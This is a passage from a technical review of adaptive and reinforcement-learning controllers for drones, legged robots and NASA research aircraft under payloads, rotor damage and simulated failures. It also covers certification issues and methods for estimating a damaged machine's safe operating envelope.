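The results above are average errors in flights that stayed under control, but *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counts crashes. A drone with reversible rotors starts on the ground, either upright or upside down, and must take off and reach a stable hover. It succeeded in 10 of 10 trials unloaded and 8 of 10 with added weight. With a simpler low-level controller, it succeeded in 8 of 10 trials unloaded and 4 of 10 with added weight.

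The better low-level controller compares the measured and desired angular acceleration and adjusts the motors to correct the difference. It compensates for many alterations without identifying them, so the learned policy has less to adapt to. Ten trials per controller are too few to be sure of the benefit under load, because two equally reliable controllers would show a gap at least as large as 8 successes versus 4 about one time in six.

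### Weakened and mismatched rotors

Added weight in the middle of a drone affects all its rotors equally, but a damaged propeller tips the drone to one side. *MAVEN* trained a separate policy for this fault on simulated drones that had lost 10 to 50% of one rotor's thrust. On the real drone, the researchers replaced one propeller with a smaller one. They tested three replacements, each on a different arm, which reduced that rotor's thrust at a typical hover setting by about 30%, 45% and 70%. The drone completed both test courses with every replacement, six flights in all, even though the 70% loss was well outside the training range.

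The simulations give better evidence about reliability because each condition had 100 random courses. With a 60% loss, the adaptive policy completed just over 70% of them, the policy from domain randomization completed 31%, and one trained only on a healthy drone completed none. A real drone with a 70% chance of success on each flight would complete two out of two about half the time, so the two real flights with the weakest propeller are compatible with a policy that crashes fairly often.

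This fault was close to the physical limit. The drone's maximum thrust is 3.5 times its weight, so each healthy rotor can lift 87.5% of the weight. The drone can hover without spinning only if each of its four rotors lifts 25% of the weight, so a rotor can lose at most 71% of its maximum thrust. If the smallest propeller lost 70% at full power as well as at hover, it could produce only about 5% more thrust than it needed.

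At a 60% loss, the weak rotor can still lift 35% of the weight, so hovering is feasible. The courses had no time limit that required fast flight. A slower policy might have completed some of the courses that this one failed, so the failures do not show that the task was infeasible.

Eschmann and colleagues made a milder change, replacing one, two and then three of a drone's two-blade propellers with three-blade ones. Mismatched propellers were new to the policy, since all the simulated drones in training had four identical ones. The policy kept the real drone stable with each combination and could still follow trajectories. It also flew a drone with a flexible frame, although every simulated frame had been rigid.

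This generality reduced accuracy only slightly. On a figure-eight course with 5.5-second laps, the policy's typical error on a Crazyflie was 19 cm, compared with 17 cm for a policy that other researchers had trained for that drone alone.

### Legged robots with locked or missing limbs

Walking robots can be tested more harshly than flying ones because a fall usually does less damage than a crash. Li and colleagues used the Unitree Go2, a 15.7 kg four-legged robot. In training, they varied the trunk's mass from 3 kg below normal to 7 kg above, and restricted the joints to between zero and half of their normal range. On the real robot, they either restricted the front right leg or placed battery packs on the trunk. For comparison, they ran the same policy with a fixed description of the unaltered robot. A trial counted as a failure if the robot fell or a joint moved too fast.

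| Change | Successes without adaptation | Successes with adaptation | Average time to failure, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg limited to 30% of its range | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 s, 13 s |
| Leg limited to 10% of its range | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 s, 4 s |
| 2.5 kg payload | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 s, 12 s |
| 5 kg payload | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 s, 10 s |

With adaptation, the robot kept its restricted leg on the ground and used it as a crutch. Under the heavy payload, it lowered its trunk and kept its feet on the ground for longer.

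All four changes were inside the training range, yet the robot failed half its trials with the 5 kg payload and most of those with the tightest restriction. Li and colleagues describe the result as stable locomotion under a 5 kg payload, which overstates a 50% success rate. Slow inference probably did not cause the failures, since the estimates settled within about 0.4 seconds. The robot may have been too weak for the task, or the simulation may have represented the loaded robot poorly.

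Running the policy on the real robot with the true values in place of the estimates would help to separate these explanations. Li and colleagues did this in simulation and found that the policy performed nearly as well with the estimates. The reported trials on the real robot lack this comparison, although a battery pack is easy to weigh. If the robot had also fallen when the policy was given the correct mass, better estimation could not have helped.

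The restricted leg was also a simulated fault, in which the robot's own motors pushed back whenever a joint left its permitted range. The joint sensors and the other parts of the leg still worked, which may not be true after a real collision.

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) tested a wider variety of changes with a much longer memory. It trained one policy on randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy's memory can reach back about 18 seconds and continues through a fall, so each new attempt can draw on previous ones. When the researchers locked one knee of a real robot, it walked on its other three legs, although training had not included this fault. When they locked the wheels of a wheeled robot, it began to walk. The policy also kept robots walking on stilts and with added mass. These demonstrations show that one policy can adapt to very different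 changes, but not how reliably.

Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on ten robot models it had not trained on, with 1,000 randomized environments for each. They scored it by the distance the robot covered towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy averaged 0.96 at the start and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, compared with 0.99 for policies trained on each robot. A policy with a simpler form of memory averaged only 0.37, so giving a network some memory is not enough alone.

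Learning from falls requires a machine that can recover from them, and the proof by Chen and colleagues relied on one. A person can set a small robot back on its feet, but a drone that falls from altitude usually can't try again.

*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) tested the most severe damage, on a robot made of detachable leg modules. The researchers trained expert policies for simulated robots with different limbs missing, then trained one network on the experts' movements. On the real robot, they cut one hind leg at a random point, removed both hind legs, or left only a single module. In all three cases, none of which had appeared in training, the network moved the robot farther than its original policy did. On the intact robot, the network and the original policy showed no statistically significant difference.

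These tests measured distance travelled, which is a lenient standard. A single module that drags itself forward scores better than one that stays put, but a drone needs continuous control to stay in the air.

### Failures of adaptation

Adaptation can also fail on unaltered hardware. Mukherjee, Gonultas and colleagues (2024), in *Neural L1 Adaptive Control of Vehicle Lateral Dynamics*, tested an L1 adaptive controller on a small self-driving research car. The car had to follow a circle of 2.5 m radius at 1 m/s, over a ramp and two wooden planks. The researchers added a disturbance to the steering commands and noise to the position measurements.

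After the second plank, the car began to weave, and the swings grew until it left the circle without completing a lap. The controller's estimate of the disturbance also drifted from the true value towards the end of the run. A version that added a neural network to the L1 controller completed the lap.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the failure to the ramp and planks, but they also report that the L1 controller failed to complete a lap at 0.5 m/s with no obstacles, so the obstacles cannot be the whole explanation. An L1 controller depends heavily on the choice of its filter, so one setting on one car does not show that the method would fail in general. The experiment does show that a controller designed to be both adaptive and robust can become unstable under a combination of ordinary disturbances.

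Eschmann and colleagues found a milder failure in their own policy, with some of the drones oscillating slowly in height. They reproduced the oscillation in simulation by delaying the velocity measurement by 10 to 30 milliseconds, and suspected that communication delays had caused it on the real drones. The policy appears to estimate the effect of its commands from changes in velocity, so a delay distorts its information about how the drone responds as well as its feedback.

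The policy handled mixed propellers and a doubled take-off weight, but a delay of a few hundredths of a second made some drones oscillate. Training had varied the parameters that a payload changes but had not included the delay. Eschmann and colleagues concluded that effects missing from training, such as this delay, mattered much more than errors in the drone's parameters.

### How far the tests went

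Few of these experiments continued until the robot failed. Eschmann and colleagues flew five of their smallest drones around faster and faster courses until tracking broke down. Two of these drones were pushed further, and both stayed stable but overshot so much that the figure-eight was barely recognisable. The researchers did not push all the larger drones this far because they wanted to avoid crashes. There is therefore less evidence about the limits of the heavier machines, for which those limits matter most.

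For three of the drone tests, the published thrust figures make it possible to compare the most severe test with the point at which the drone can no longer hover.

| Change | Edge of training range | Most severe real test | Calculated hover limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total mass of the 330 g drone | 500 g | 550 g | 1,155 g |
| Mass added to the 31.5 g drone | 32% | 25% | 92% |
| Thrust lost by one rotor | 50% | 70% | 71% |

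The limits assume full battery power and leave no thrust for manoeuvres, so the practical limits are lower. The 550 g flight in the first row tested the policy 10% beyond its training range, but the drone was still far from its physical limit, with twice the thrust it needed to hover. Only the rotor test came close to the physical limit.

The experimenters also chose what to change, and usually made one change of known size to a robot that was otherwise in good condition. In the *MAVEN* flights, an external camera system supplied accurate position and attitude throughout. Real damage is seldom this limited. El Al flight 1862 lost two engines, part of its hydraulic system and the front of one wing together. Repeated trials can measure how reliably a policy handles a 5 kg payload, but the success rate across chosen changes does not predict the success rate in accidents, because the experimenters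 did not sample those changes from accidents.

Because the experimenters choose the hardware changes, they also know the true load or fault and can check an estimate against it, which accident investigators can rarely do.

### Whether the policies report their limits

None of these experiments tested a policy that warned its operator of an approaching limit. The policies adapted silently, as the X-15's MH-96 did, so the operator had to judge from the robot's movements how much capability remained. Several of the policies do compute information that a warning system could use.

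Li and colleagues chose physical estimates for their real robot partly because people can inspect them. A display could show that the robot is carrying about 5 kg and, based on a table of past trials, that it falls half the time with that load. The estimator in the outer-loop study could provide a similar figure for a drone, but its force estimate depends on the motor signals and assumes that all the motors respond alike. The researchers warn that uneven wear would make the estimate less accurate. The operator might then see a wrong payload figure when the real problem is a failing motor.

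Eschmann and colleagues showed that a policy can contain useful information that does not appear in its output. They fitted a linear formula that uses the policy's 16 memory values to predict each simulated drone's maximum thrust divided by its weight. The formula explained about 95% of the variation between drones, with a typical error of about 0.2.

That accuracy may be enough for control but is rather coarse for a safety limit. For a drone with a true ratio of 1.6, the steepest bank at constant height is 51 degrees. Estimates of 1.4 and 1.8 would give 44 and 56 degrees. An operator who relied on the higher figure could order a turn too steep for the drone to maintain its height. A recent history of gentle flight also provides little evidence about maximum thrust. It shows how strongly the drone responds to moderate commands, but a weak battery might limit thrust only near full power.

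Actuator use is a simpler indicator. In the *MAVEN* simulations, the share of flight time above 80% throttle rose from 69% for a 260 g drone to 99% for a 550 g one. An autopilot can measure this without estimating the mass. But the policy was trained to fly as fast as possible, so it used high throttle even on a light drone. A warning based on throttle would have to compare current throttle use with normal use for the same manoeuvre.

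Some methods discard evidence that they have reached the edge of their range. When an update takes a fitted value outside preset bounds, the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues moves it back to the nearest bound. The policy then receives the same value whether the real disturbance is slightly or far beyond that bound. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle values outside the training range, and suggest adding a detector for them. Even a count of how often the algorithm moves a value back would give the operator an early sign of trouble.

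## Flight tests: neural-network and adaptive control on aircraft

Between 2006 and 2011, NASA tested adaptive controllers on a modified F-15 fighter, a small jet-powered model of an airliner, and an F/A-18 fighter. Unlike the laboratory experiments, these tests had a person at the controls. Software simulated failures by freezing a tail surface or moving healthy surfaces in ways that made the aircraft less stable, and the crew could end the simulation at any moment.

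Test pilots graded the results on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). The pilot judges, in order, whether the aircraft is controllable, whether the task can be done adequately with a tolerable workload, and whether the aircraft is satisfactory as it is. Ratings of 1 to 3 mean satisfactory, 4 to 6 mean adequate but in need of improvement, and 7 to 9 mean that the pilot cannot do the task adequately. The ratings are a ranking with unequal steps, so a change from 2 to 3 hardly matters, while a change from 9 to 10 could mean a crash. Each rating depends on the pilot and the task as well as the aircraft.

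### The F-15's neural network

NASA's F-15 had two extra movable surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wings. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes how the aircraft's controller worked.

1. A reference model turned the pilot's stick movement into a desired rotation.
2. A simplified model of the aircraft, run in reverse, calculated the surface movements that should produce that rotation. Engineers call this dynamic inversion.
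3. Ordinary feedback corrected part of the remaining error.
4. A neural network added a further correction.

The network was very simple. Its correction was a weighted sum of inputs such as the commanded acceleration, the tracking error and the angle of attack, with 7 weights for pitch, 6 for roll and 10 for yaw. During flight, each weight *w* changed according to

*w*′ = −*G*(*eb* + *L*|*e*|*w*)

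where *e* is the error signal, *b* is the input that *w* multiplies, *G* sets the speed of adaptation and *L* is a damping factor. The damping term pulls the weight towards zero only while there is an error, so it avoids the constant pull of ordinary leakage. The engineers also capped the weights and added dead zones, set at 120% of the errors they saw when flying a healthy aircraft in the simulator.

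The network needed no information about what had failed. It adapted by changing its weights in flight, unlike the drone policy of Eschmann and colleagues.

### What cut the network off

The network ran on a computer with no backup, so its worst failure would be a sudden, sustained, full-size command. Larson, Burken and colleagues explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* why fixed limits on the aircraft's motion were not enough. In a simulated pitch-up failure, the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

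The engineers therefore monitored the network's command instead of the aircraft's response. Their "floating limiter" placed a window around the current command, within which the command could change as fast as the network required. The window moved only slowly, which allowed the gradual change needed to rebalance a lopsided aircraft. When a command reached the edge, the limiter slowed it and stopped the learning. If the command stayed there for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the aircraft returned to its conventional control laws. In the same simulated failure, the limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g.

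The limiter worked in flight, although aggressive flying disconnected the system a few times. But the engineers had set the window's speed separately for each type and size of failure, so the monitor's settings depended on the failure being known in advance. Disconnecting the network also returned the pilot to an undamaged aircraft, which would not be possible after a real collision.

### A frozen tail surface

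The harder of the two simulated failures froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. Pulling the stick back then produced half the normal pitching force and also rolled the aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes measured more roll than pitch from a fore-and-aft stick movement.

Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft at 20,000 feet (6.1 km) and Mach 0.75. The table gives their ratings for holding position precisely. Both rated the healthy aircraft 2.

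| Left stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from normal | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from normal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

With the stabilator 2 degrees off, pilot A found the aircraft more responsive with the network on, which was consistent with measurements showing about 30% less unwanted roll. With the same failure, pilot B got into a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it rolling back and forth.

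Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation by freezing the weights at their recorded values in a linear model and changing them one at a time. The main cause was a weight that fed roll into the pitch command. It reduced the unwanted pitching, as intended, but also distorted the response to roll commands. A larger value of one roll weight would have restored a normal response. That weight stayed small partly because formation flying is mostly a pitch task. The roll errors also remained inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating, so the network could not use them to correct the problem.

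A harder task, aiming a gunsight at an aircraft in a 3 g turn, gave similarly mixed results. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that adaptation improved pilot A's rating for getting onto the target from 5 to 3 when the stabilator was frozen at its normal position. When it was frozen 2 degrees away from that position, pilot B's ratings for staying on target worsened with adaptation, from 2.5 to 6 in pitch and from 3 to 6 in roll.

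The pilots also tried training the network with a few sharp pitch movements before the task. This improved pilot A's rating for getting onto the target from 4 to 3 at one frozen position and worsened it from 3 to 5 at another. The handling therefore depended partly on what the pilot had done beforehand.

The project aimed to improve ratings by one full level on the rating scale. The failures left little room for that, because the ordinary feedback already handled them fairly well and most ratings without the network were 3 or 4.

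### A less stable F-15

The network was more successful when the failure affected only pitch. The F-15's canards normally moved with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft stable. Engineers multiplied this movement by a chosen factor. A factor of −1, for instance, made the canards move as far as usual but in the opposite direction.

Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports stability margins measured while the pilot moved the stick back and forth faster and faster. The table converts these margins into the loss of loop gain and the extra delay the aircraft could tolerate before becoming unstable.

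| Canard factor | Tolerable gain loss, network off | Tolerable gain loss, network on | Tolerable delay, network off | Tolerable delay, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 0.24 s | 0.21 s |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 0.24 s | 0.20 s |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 0.21 s | 0.22 s |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 0.15 s | 0.21 s |
| −1.75 | 7% | not flown | 0.12 s | not flown |

At −1.5, the network more than doubled the loss of gain that the loop could tolerate. For the two mildest failures, it slightly reduced the delay the loop could tolerate, because it raised the loop's gain when the margin was still adequate.

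These margins describe the network with its weights held at their average values, but in flight the weights kept changing as the pilot repeated the stick movements at −1.5, and one reached its cap. The loop gain rose again, which brought the aircraft closer to the model's response but reduced its margin against fast oscillations. The update law responded only to tracking error. Bosworth suggested adding a measurement of the stability margin, or relaxing the reference model so that the aircraft could follow it with less gain.

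In the 2006 tests, pilots rated the aircraft's handling at factors of 0.2 and −0.5. At −0.5, the more severe failure, pilot A's ratings with the network were equal to or better than those without it on every task. In the gunsight task, pilot B found pitch slightly better and roll worse with the network.

### The redesigned network

Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, found a more basic flaw in the first network. One of its inputs was the output of the ordinary feedback, calculated from the same error that drove the learning. The input and the learning signal usually had the same sign, so their product tended to push that input's weight in one direction. A delay of 50 to 60 milliseconds between the network and the flight computer made this worse. Every stick movement produced a brief error that no weight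 could remove, and the weight grew in response. The higher gain eventually caused oscillations.

The redesign removed that input and used one smaller dead zone per axis. It also slowed learning during violent manoeuvres, added sideslip to the inputs and made unused weights decay. When the aircraft rolled from side to side with the stabilator frozen, the largest error in roll rate was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation, about the same or worse with the first network, and 7 with the new one. The pilots' average ratings for precise formation flying were 4 without adaptation, 5 with the first network and 3 with the new one.

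The halved error is better evidence than the ratings. The average of 5 for the first network appears to combine pilot A's 3 with pilot B's 7 for roll. The average of 4 without adaptation appears to include the 5 that pilot A gave before getting used to the failure. Without that rating, the average would be 3.5, and the new network's advantage would shrink to half a point. Burken and colleagues call for more ratings. They had redesigned the network after studying this failure, so the second round of flights does not show how the network would handle a different failure.

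### Nine control laws on a model airliner

AirSTAR, NASA's programme for flying small aircraft in conditions too dangerous for large ones, allowed researchers to test more severe failures. Its 26 kg twin-engined jet was a 5.5% scale model of an airliner, with its weight distributed so that it moved like the full-size aircraft, only faster. A pilot on the ground flew it using a computer-generated view, and a second pilot who could see the aircraft was ready to take over.

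In *A Piloted Evaluation of Damage Accommodating Flight Control*, Cunningham, Cox and colleagues compared nine control laws over eight flights in 2010, all flown by one pilot. The task took place 1,000 feet above the ground. The pilot started 100 feet (30 m) above and to the left of an imaginary runway target and had about 15 seconds to line up and reach it with the wings level.

Engineers simulated both failures by using spare sections of the elevator and the spoilers to work against the aircraft's natural stability. The milder failure left the aircraft roughly neutral in pitch and roll, with almost no tendency to return to steady flight, and the other made it unstable in both. Each also halved the effect of the elevator. In a separate test, engineers added delay to the commands in steps of 5 milliseconds until the aircraft's oscillations kept growing.

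| Control law | Delay reached | No failure | Neutral | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite adaptive, added to a linear law | 65 ms | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| L1 adaptive | 105 ms | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Derivative-free adaptive, added to a linear law | 105 ms | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| H-infinity (robust) | 185 ms | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Linear, also controlling the engines | 110 ms | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Linear with integral control | 70 ms | 4 | 7 | 9 |
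| Linear | 200 ms | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Simple stability augmentation | over 200 ms | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Stick connected directly to surfaces | not tested | 4 | 10 | not flown |

The fairest comparison is between the composite adaptive law and the linear law with integral control, which Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky describe in *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation* as one robust linear controller flown with and without adaptation. Adaptation improved the rating by three points in the neutral case and two in the unstable case, and reduced the tolerable delay by only 5 milliseconds. The adaptive flight had lighter turbulence, which the pilot thought could affect a rating by about one point, so turbulence alone probably does not explain the difference. The derivative-free law was rated only one point better than its designers' plain linear law in the neutral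 case, and no better in the unstable case.

The best fixed law, H-infinity, matched L1 in the neutral case, but the pilot lost control with it when the aircraft became unstable. Simple stability augmentation tolerated the most delay but had the worst rating in the neutral case of any law with feedback. A law's tolerance of delay therefore did not predict how well it handled lost stability.

None of the laws let the pilot complete the task adequately with the unstable aircraft. The L1 law received a rating of 7, with roll swings of about 50 degrees. With the composite law, the oscillations repeatedly grew and then suddenly died away, and the pilot wondered whether the adaptation was responsible. The best-rated adaptive laws kept the aircraft controllable, but it would probably not have landed safely.

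Cunningham and colleagues call the experiment an initial screening study. They had only one rating for most combinations, and the pilot always flew the failures in order of severity. *Practical Application of a Subscale Transport Aircraft for Flight Research*, by Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, describes further limits of small models. AirSTAR's models rotate about 4.3 times as fast as a full-size airliner, while the pilot's reactions are no faster, and their aerodynamic results apply only below Mach 0.45. An "adequate" arrival could be 24 feet to one side, which scales to about 130 metres for an airliner and would miss the runway. The ratings are therefore useful for comparing the control laws, but they do not predict how an airliner would handle.

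### When the pilot adapts too

The first time pilot A flew the F-15 with a frozen stabilator and no network, the ratings were 6 for moving into position and 5 for staying there. On a later flight with the same failure, both were 3. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilots were unconsciously moving the stick diagonally during the formation task. According to Bomben and colleagues, the pilots could compensate for most of the unwanted coupling in a pitch task like this one, but were less successful when aiming sideways. They recommended using guest pilots who had not already practised on milder failures.

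A pilot's technique also changes the data the controller learns from. Diagonal stick movements make pitch and roll rise and fall together, so the network has more trouble separating their effects. A pilot who flies gently to avoid an oscillation produces small errors, which can stay inside the dead zone and stop learning. Pilot B noticed no tendency to oscillate when flying less aggressively, so a cautious test flight might have missed the problem.

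Simulations with prerecorded stick movements cannot show how a pilot and an adaptive controller affect each other. Burken, Nguyen and Griffin, in *Adaptive Flight Control Design with Optimal Control Modification*, simulated an F/A-18 with a jammed stabilator and fixed pilot inputs. The aircraft returned to wings level with adaptation but stayed banked at 10 degrees without it. This is a useful test of the control law, but a real pilot would have reacted to the bank and so changed what the controller learned.

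NASA's F/A-18 flights were designed partly to study this interaction, and used much simpler adaptive laws. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues added these laws to a dynamic-inversion controller. The simplest version had one adjustable parameter in pitch and one in roll. Another used the same parameters with a more complex update law, and the most complex added another parameter to each axis. The simulated failures included reduced damping, a frozen stabilator, and roll commands that also pitched the aircraft.

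In ten flights in 2011, NASA tested a much simpler controller, with two adjustable parameters, and found improvements in performance and handling similar to those on the F-15. Most of the F-15 network's 23 weights may therefore have been unnecessary for such failures. The flights also revealed several harmful interactions between pilot and controller, so even a controller this simple needs testing with a pilot. The engineers identified design changes to address these interactions.

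In one AirSTAR test, engineers froze half the elevator, but adaptation and feedback hid the failure, and the pilot could not detect it with any of the feedback laws. The engineers stopped testing this failure because it did not help them distinguish good control laws from bad ones. It would still matter to an operator, because the aircraft had lost half its pitch control without feeling any different to fly. The MH-96 had masked component failures in much the same way.

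Flying real hardware also exposed errors in the engineers' models. The F-15's canard failures were milder than the simulator had predicted, which made the network's benefit harder to measure. The flexible airframe also limited the design. An early controller with very high gain resisted simulated failures well and left the network little to do, but it could have shaken the structure. Once the engineers lowered the gain, it was much harder to make the controller resist failures. They concluded that needing so much tuning contradicted the promise of a system that copes with unforeseen damage.

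### Certifying a controller that changes itself

Before an aircraft enters service, certification requires evidence that its controller meets requirements that usually include minimum stability margins. In *Robust Optimal Adaptive Control Method with Large Adaptive Gain* (2009), Nguyen identified the margin requirement as a major obstacle to certifying adaptive controllers, because engineers had no standard tool for calculating the margins of a nonlinear adaptive controller.

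Engineers can freeze the weights and calculate the margins at that moment, as Bosworth did, but this doesn't prove that the system is stable while the weights change. Consider a machine whose state is two numbers, (*x*, *y*), and a controller with two settings. At each step, setting A turns the state into (2*y*, 0) and setting B turns it into (0, 2*x*). A certifier who checked each setting separately would find it stable, because the state reaches zero within two steps. But if the controller alternates, starting with B, then (1, 0) becomes (0, 2), then (4, 0), and the state quadruples every two steps.

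One response is to design the update law so that ordinary analysis applies. Nguyen added a damping term to the standard law and showed that, when adaptation is very fast and the motion is varied enough, the tracking error behaves like that of a fixed linear system, whose margins engineers can calculate. A pilot flying a damaged aircraft gently may not vary the motion enough for this result to hold.

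Another response is to limit the harm that bad learning can do. To clear the F-15 for its research flights, Larson and colleagues wrote a pass/fail test for each software requirement. They also simulated a sudden full-size network command at every half-second of each planned manoeuvre. If the load on any monitored part of the airframe exceeded 80% of its design limit, they did not fly that manoeuvre unless further analysis cleared it.

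This approach requires a trustworthy monitor and a safe fallback controller, rather than a proof that the network learns correctly. It also requires accurate structural limits, which damage can change. Bomben and colleagues wanted the F-15 to calculate its own structural loads in flight, but the available models were too complex and unreliable.

Adaptive control has nevertheless moved beyond research aircraft. NASA included it in the baseline autopilot design for its Space Launch System rocket and tested that controller on an F/A-18, as *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* describes.

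## Methods for calculating what an altered machine can still do

A car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within 20 metres from any speed up to 17.9 m/s (64 km/h), because the stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed and *a* is the deceleration. If damage cuts the deceleration to 4.8 m/s², the highest safe speed falls to 13.9 m/s. To warn the driver, an onboard system has to detect that the brakes have changed, estimate the deceleration they can still produce, calculate the highest safe speed from that estimate, and check that the next command won't take the car above it.

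Many aircraft already warn their crews about limits. Zhang (2019) notes in *Database-driven online safe flight envelope prediction and protection* that most modern commercial and military aircraft have some form of envelope protection, which monitors quantities such as speed, angle of attack and load. These systems use fixed limits and assume that the aircraft's behaviour never changes.

### Noticing a change

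Suppose the 1.0 kg example drone picks up 50 g while its controller supplies 9.8 N of thrust. The model predicts no vertical acceleration, but the drone accelerates downwards at about 0.5 m/s². If the sensor noise is also typically 0.5 m/s², a single reading isn't enough to detect the payload.

The cumulative-sum test, a standard statistical method, adds up small deviations until noise is no longer a plausible explanation:

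new *S* = max(0, old *S* + residual − *d*)

Here the residual is the unexpected downward acceleration, and *d* is an allowance, usually half the smallest change worth detecting, which is 0.25 m/s² in this example. On a healthy drone the residual averages zero, so subtracting *d* keeps bringing *S* back towards zero. With the payload, *S* rises by about 0.25 m/s² per reading, and the system raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold. A second sum with the sign reversed can detect a lost load.

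The table gives approximate averages for 100 readings per second with independent, normally distributed noise.

| Threshold for *S* | Delay in detecting the payload | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s² | 0.1 s | 9 s |
| 5.0 m/s² | 0.2 s | 24 minutes |
| 7.5 m/s² | 0.3 s | 58 hours |

Each extra tenth of a second of delay makes false alarms about 150 times rarer. A hovering drone can easily tolerate that delay, but a machine close to the edge of its safe operating envelope may not. False alarms are more frequent in practice than in the table, because a gust pushes many consecutive readings in the same direction. Small changes take much longer to detect. A 25 g payload produces a residual equal to the allowance, so *S* has no steady upward trend, and detection takes about 1.2 seconds at the middle threshold.

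If the controller keeps updating its model, the predictions soon match the altered machine and the residual disappears, so this test can miss the change. The test therefore needs a fixed model of the healthy machine for comparison.

Added mass and weaker motors can produce the same residual, so an alarm does not identify the fault. Zhang trained classifiers to identify the type of damage and the percentage of a wing, tail or control surface lost from aerodynamic coefficients estimated in flight. In tests on a simulated Cessna Citation business jet, the classifiers missed more damage and gave more false reports as sensor noise and outside disturbances increased.

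### Estimating the new properties

Suppose the driver tests the damaged brakes twice, with a measurement error of at most 1.0 m/s². A reading of 5.0 means the true deceleration is between 4.0 and 6.0, and a second reading of 4.6 means it is between 3.6 and 5.6. Both readings are within the error limit only if the deceleration is between 4.0 and 5.6. The midpoint, 4.8, is a reasonable best estimate, but the safe speed should be calculated from the lower bound. At 4.0 m/s² the car can stop within 20 metres from 12.6 m/s, so that is the speed to report. The midpoint would give 13.9 m/s. If the true deceleration were 4.0, a driver travelling at that speed would need 24 metres to stop and would hit an obstacle 20 metres away at 5.7 m/s.

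*Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (Naderi, Hegazy and Alanwar, 2025) applies a similar idea to many unknown parameters at once. The method represents all the plausible models as a zonotope, which is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. With one parameter, a zonotope is an interval. Each measurement updates the zonotope, and a forgetting factor enlarges the older uncertainty to allow for slow changes in the machine.

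Naderi and colleagues prove that the true model stays inside the set if the maximum noise level is known, the change in the parameters at each step is limited, and the motion is varied enough. A sudden failure can change the parameters by more than this limit. If earlier tests had put the car's deceleration between 7.6 and 8.4 m/s², no value would fit both those tests and the new reading of 5.0. The system should then discard the old interval and start again, since the contradiction is evidence of a change.

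*On-Line Safe Flight Envelope Determination for Impaired Aircraft*, by Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues at NASA and DLR, the German aerospace centre, describes a program that estimates probabilities instead of strict bounds. The program calculates the forces on an aircraft from its accelerometer readings and fits coefficients relating lift and drag to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A Bayesian method gives the most probable coefficients and their uncertainty, which grows if the aircraft flies too steadily for the program to separate the coefficients. The program takes thrust as known, so an engine that delivers less thrust than its setting indicates would distort the estimated drag.

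### The conditions the aircraft can hold

The program then calculates the trim envelope, which contains the combinations of speed and climb angle that the aircraft can hold steadily. With no sideslip, its simplified equations are

*mV*′ = *T* − *D* − *W* sin *γ*

*mVγ*′ = *L* cos *φ* − *W* cos *γ*

where *m* is the mass, *V* the speed, *γ* the climb angle, *φ* the bank angle, *T* the thrust, *D* the drag, *W* the weight and *L* the lift. In steady flight both left-hand sides are zero. The second equation gives the lift the aircraft needs, and so its angle of attack, and the first gives the thrust. If both are within their limits, the aircraft can hold that condition. The program also checks whether the condition is stable. It tested 5,029 combinations in 21 milliseconds on a laptop.

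Lombaerts and colleagues tried the method on a simulated 120-tonne twin-engined jet in its landing configuration. In one case, ice reduced the lift coefficients by 20% and increased the drag coefficients by 20%. In a harsher case, ice also lowered the angle of attack at which the wing stalls and loses lift. The table is derived from their equations.

| Condition | Stall angle | Slowest level flight | Steepest level bank at 66 m/s |
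|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 14.5° | 53 m/s | 49° |
| Ice | 14.5° | 60 m/s | 35° |
| Ice and earlier stall | 8° | 70 m/s | none |

The last two rows show a weakness in the method. The aircraft can measure lost lift in ordinary flight, but it can't measure its new stall angle without getting close to a stall. Lombaerts and colleagues chose the 8-degree figure for the example. A system that detected the lost lift but kept the old stall angle would report a minimum speed 10 m/s too low.

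Other faults reduce the maximum speed. In one case, the stabiliser (the adjustable part of the tail) was misaligned by 8 degrees, so the elevators had to hold the nose down. They reached their limit at 100 m/s in level flight, whereas the aircraft could normally fly at 135 m/s. The program shows such limits on the pilot's main display, and airline crews later tried this display in a simulator.

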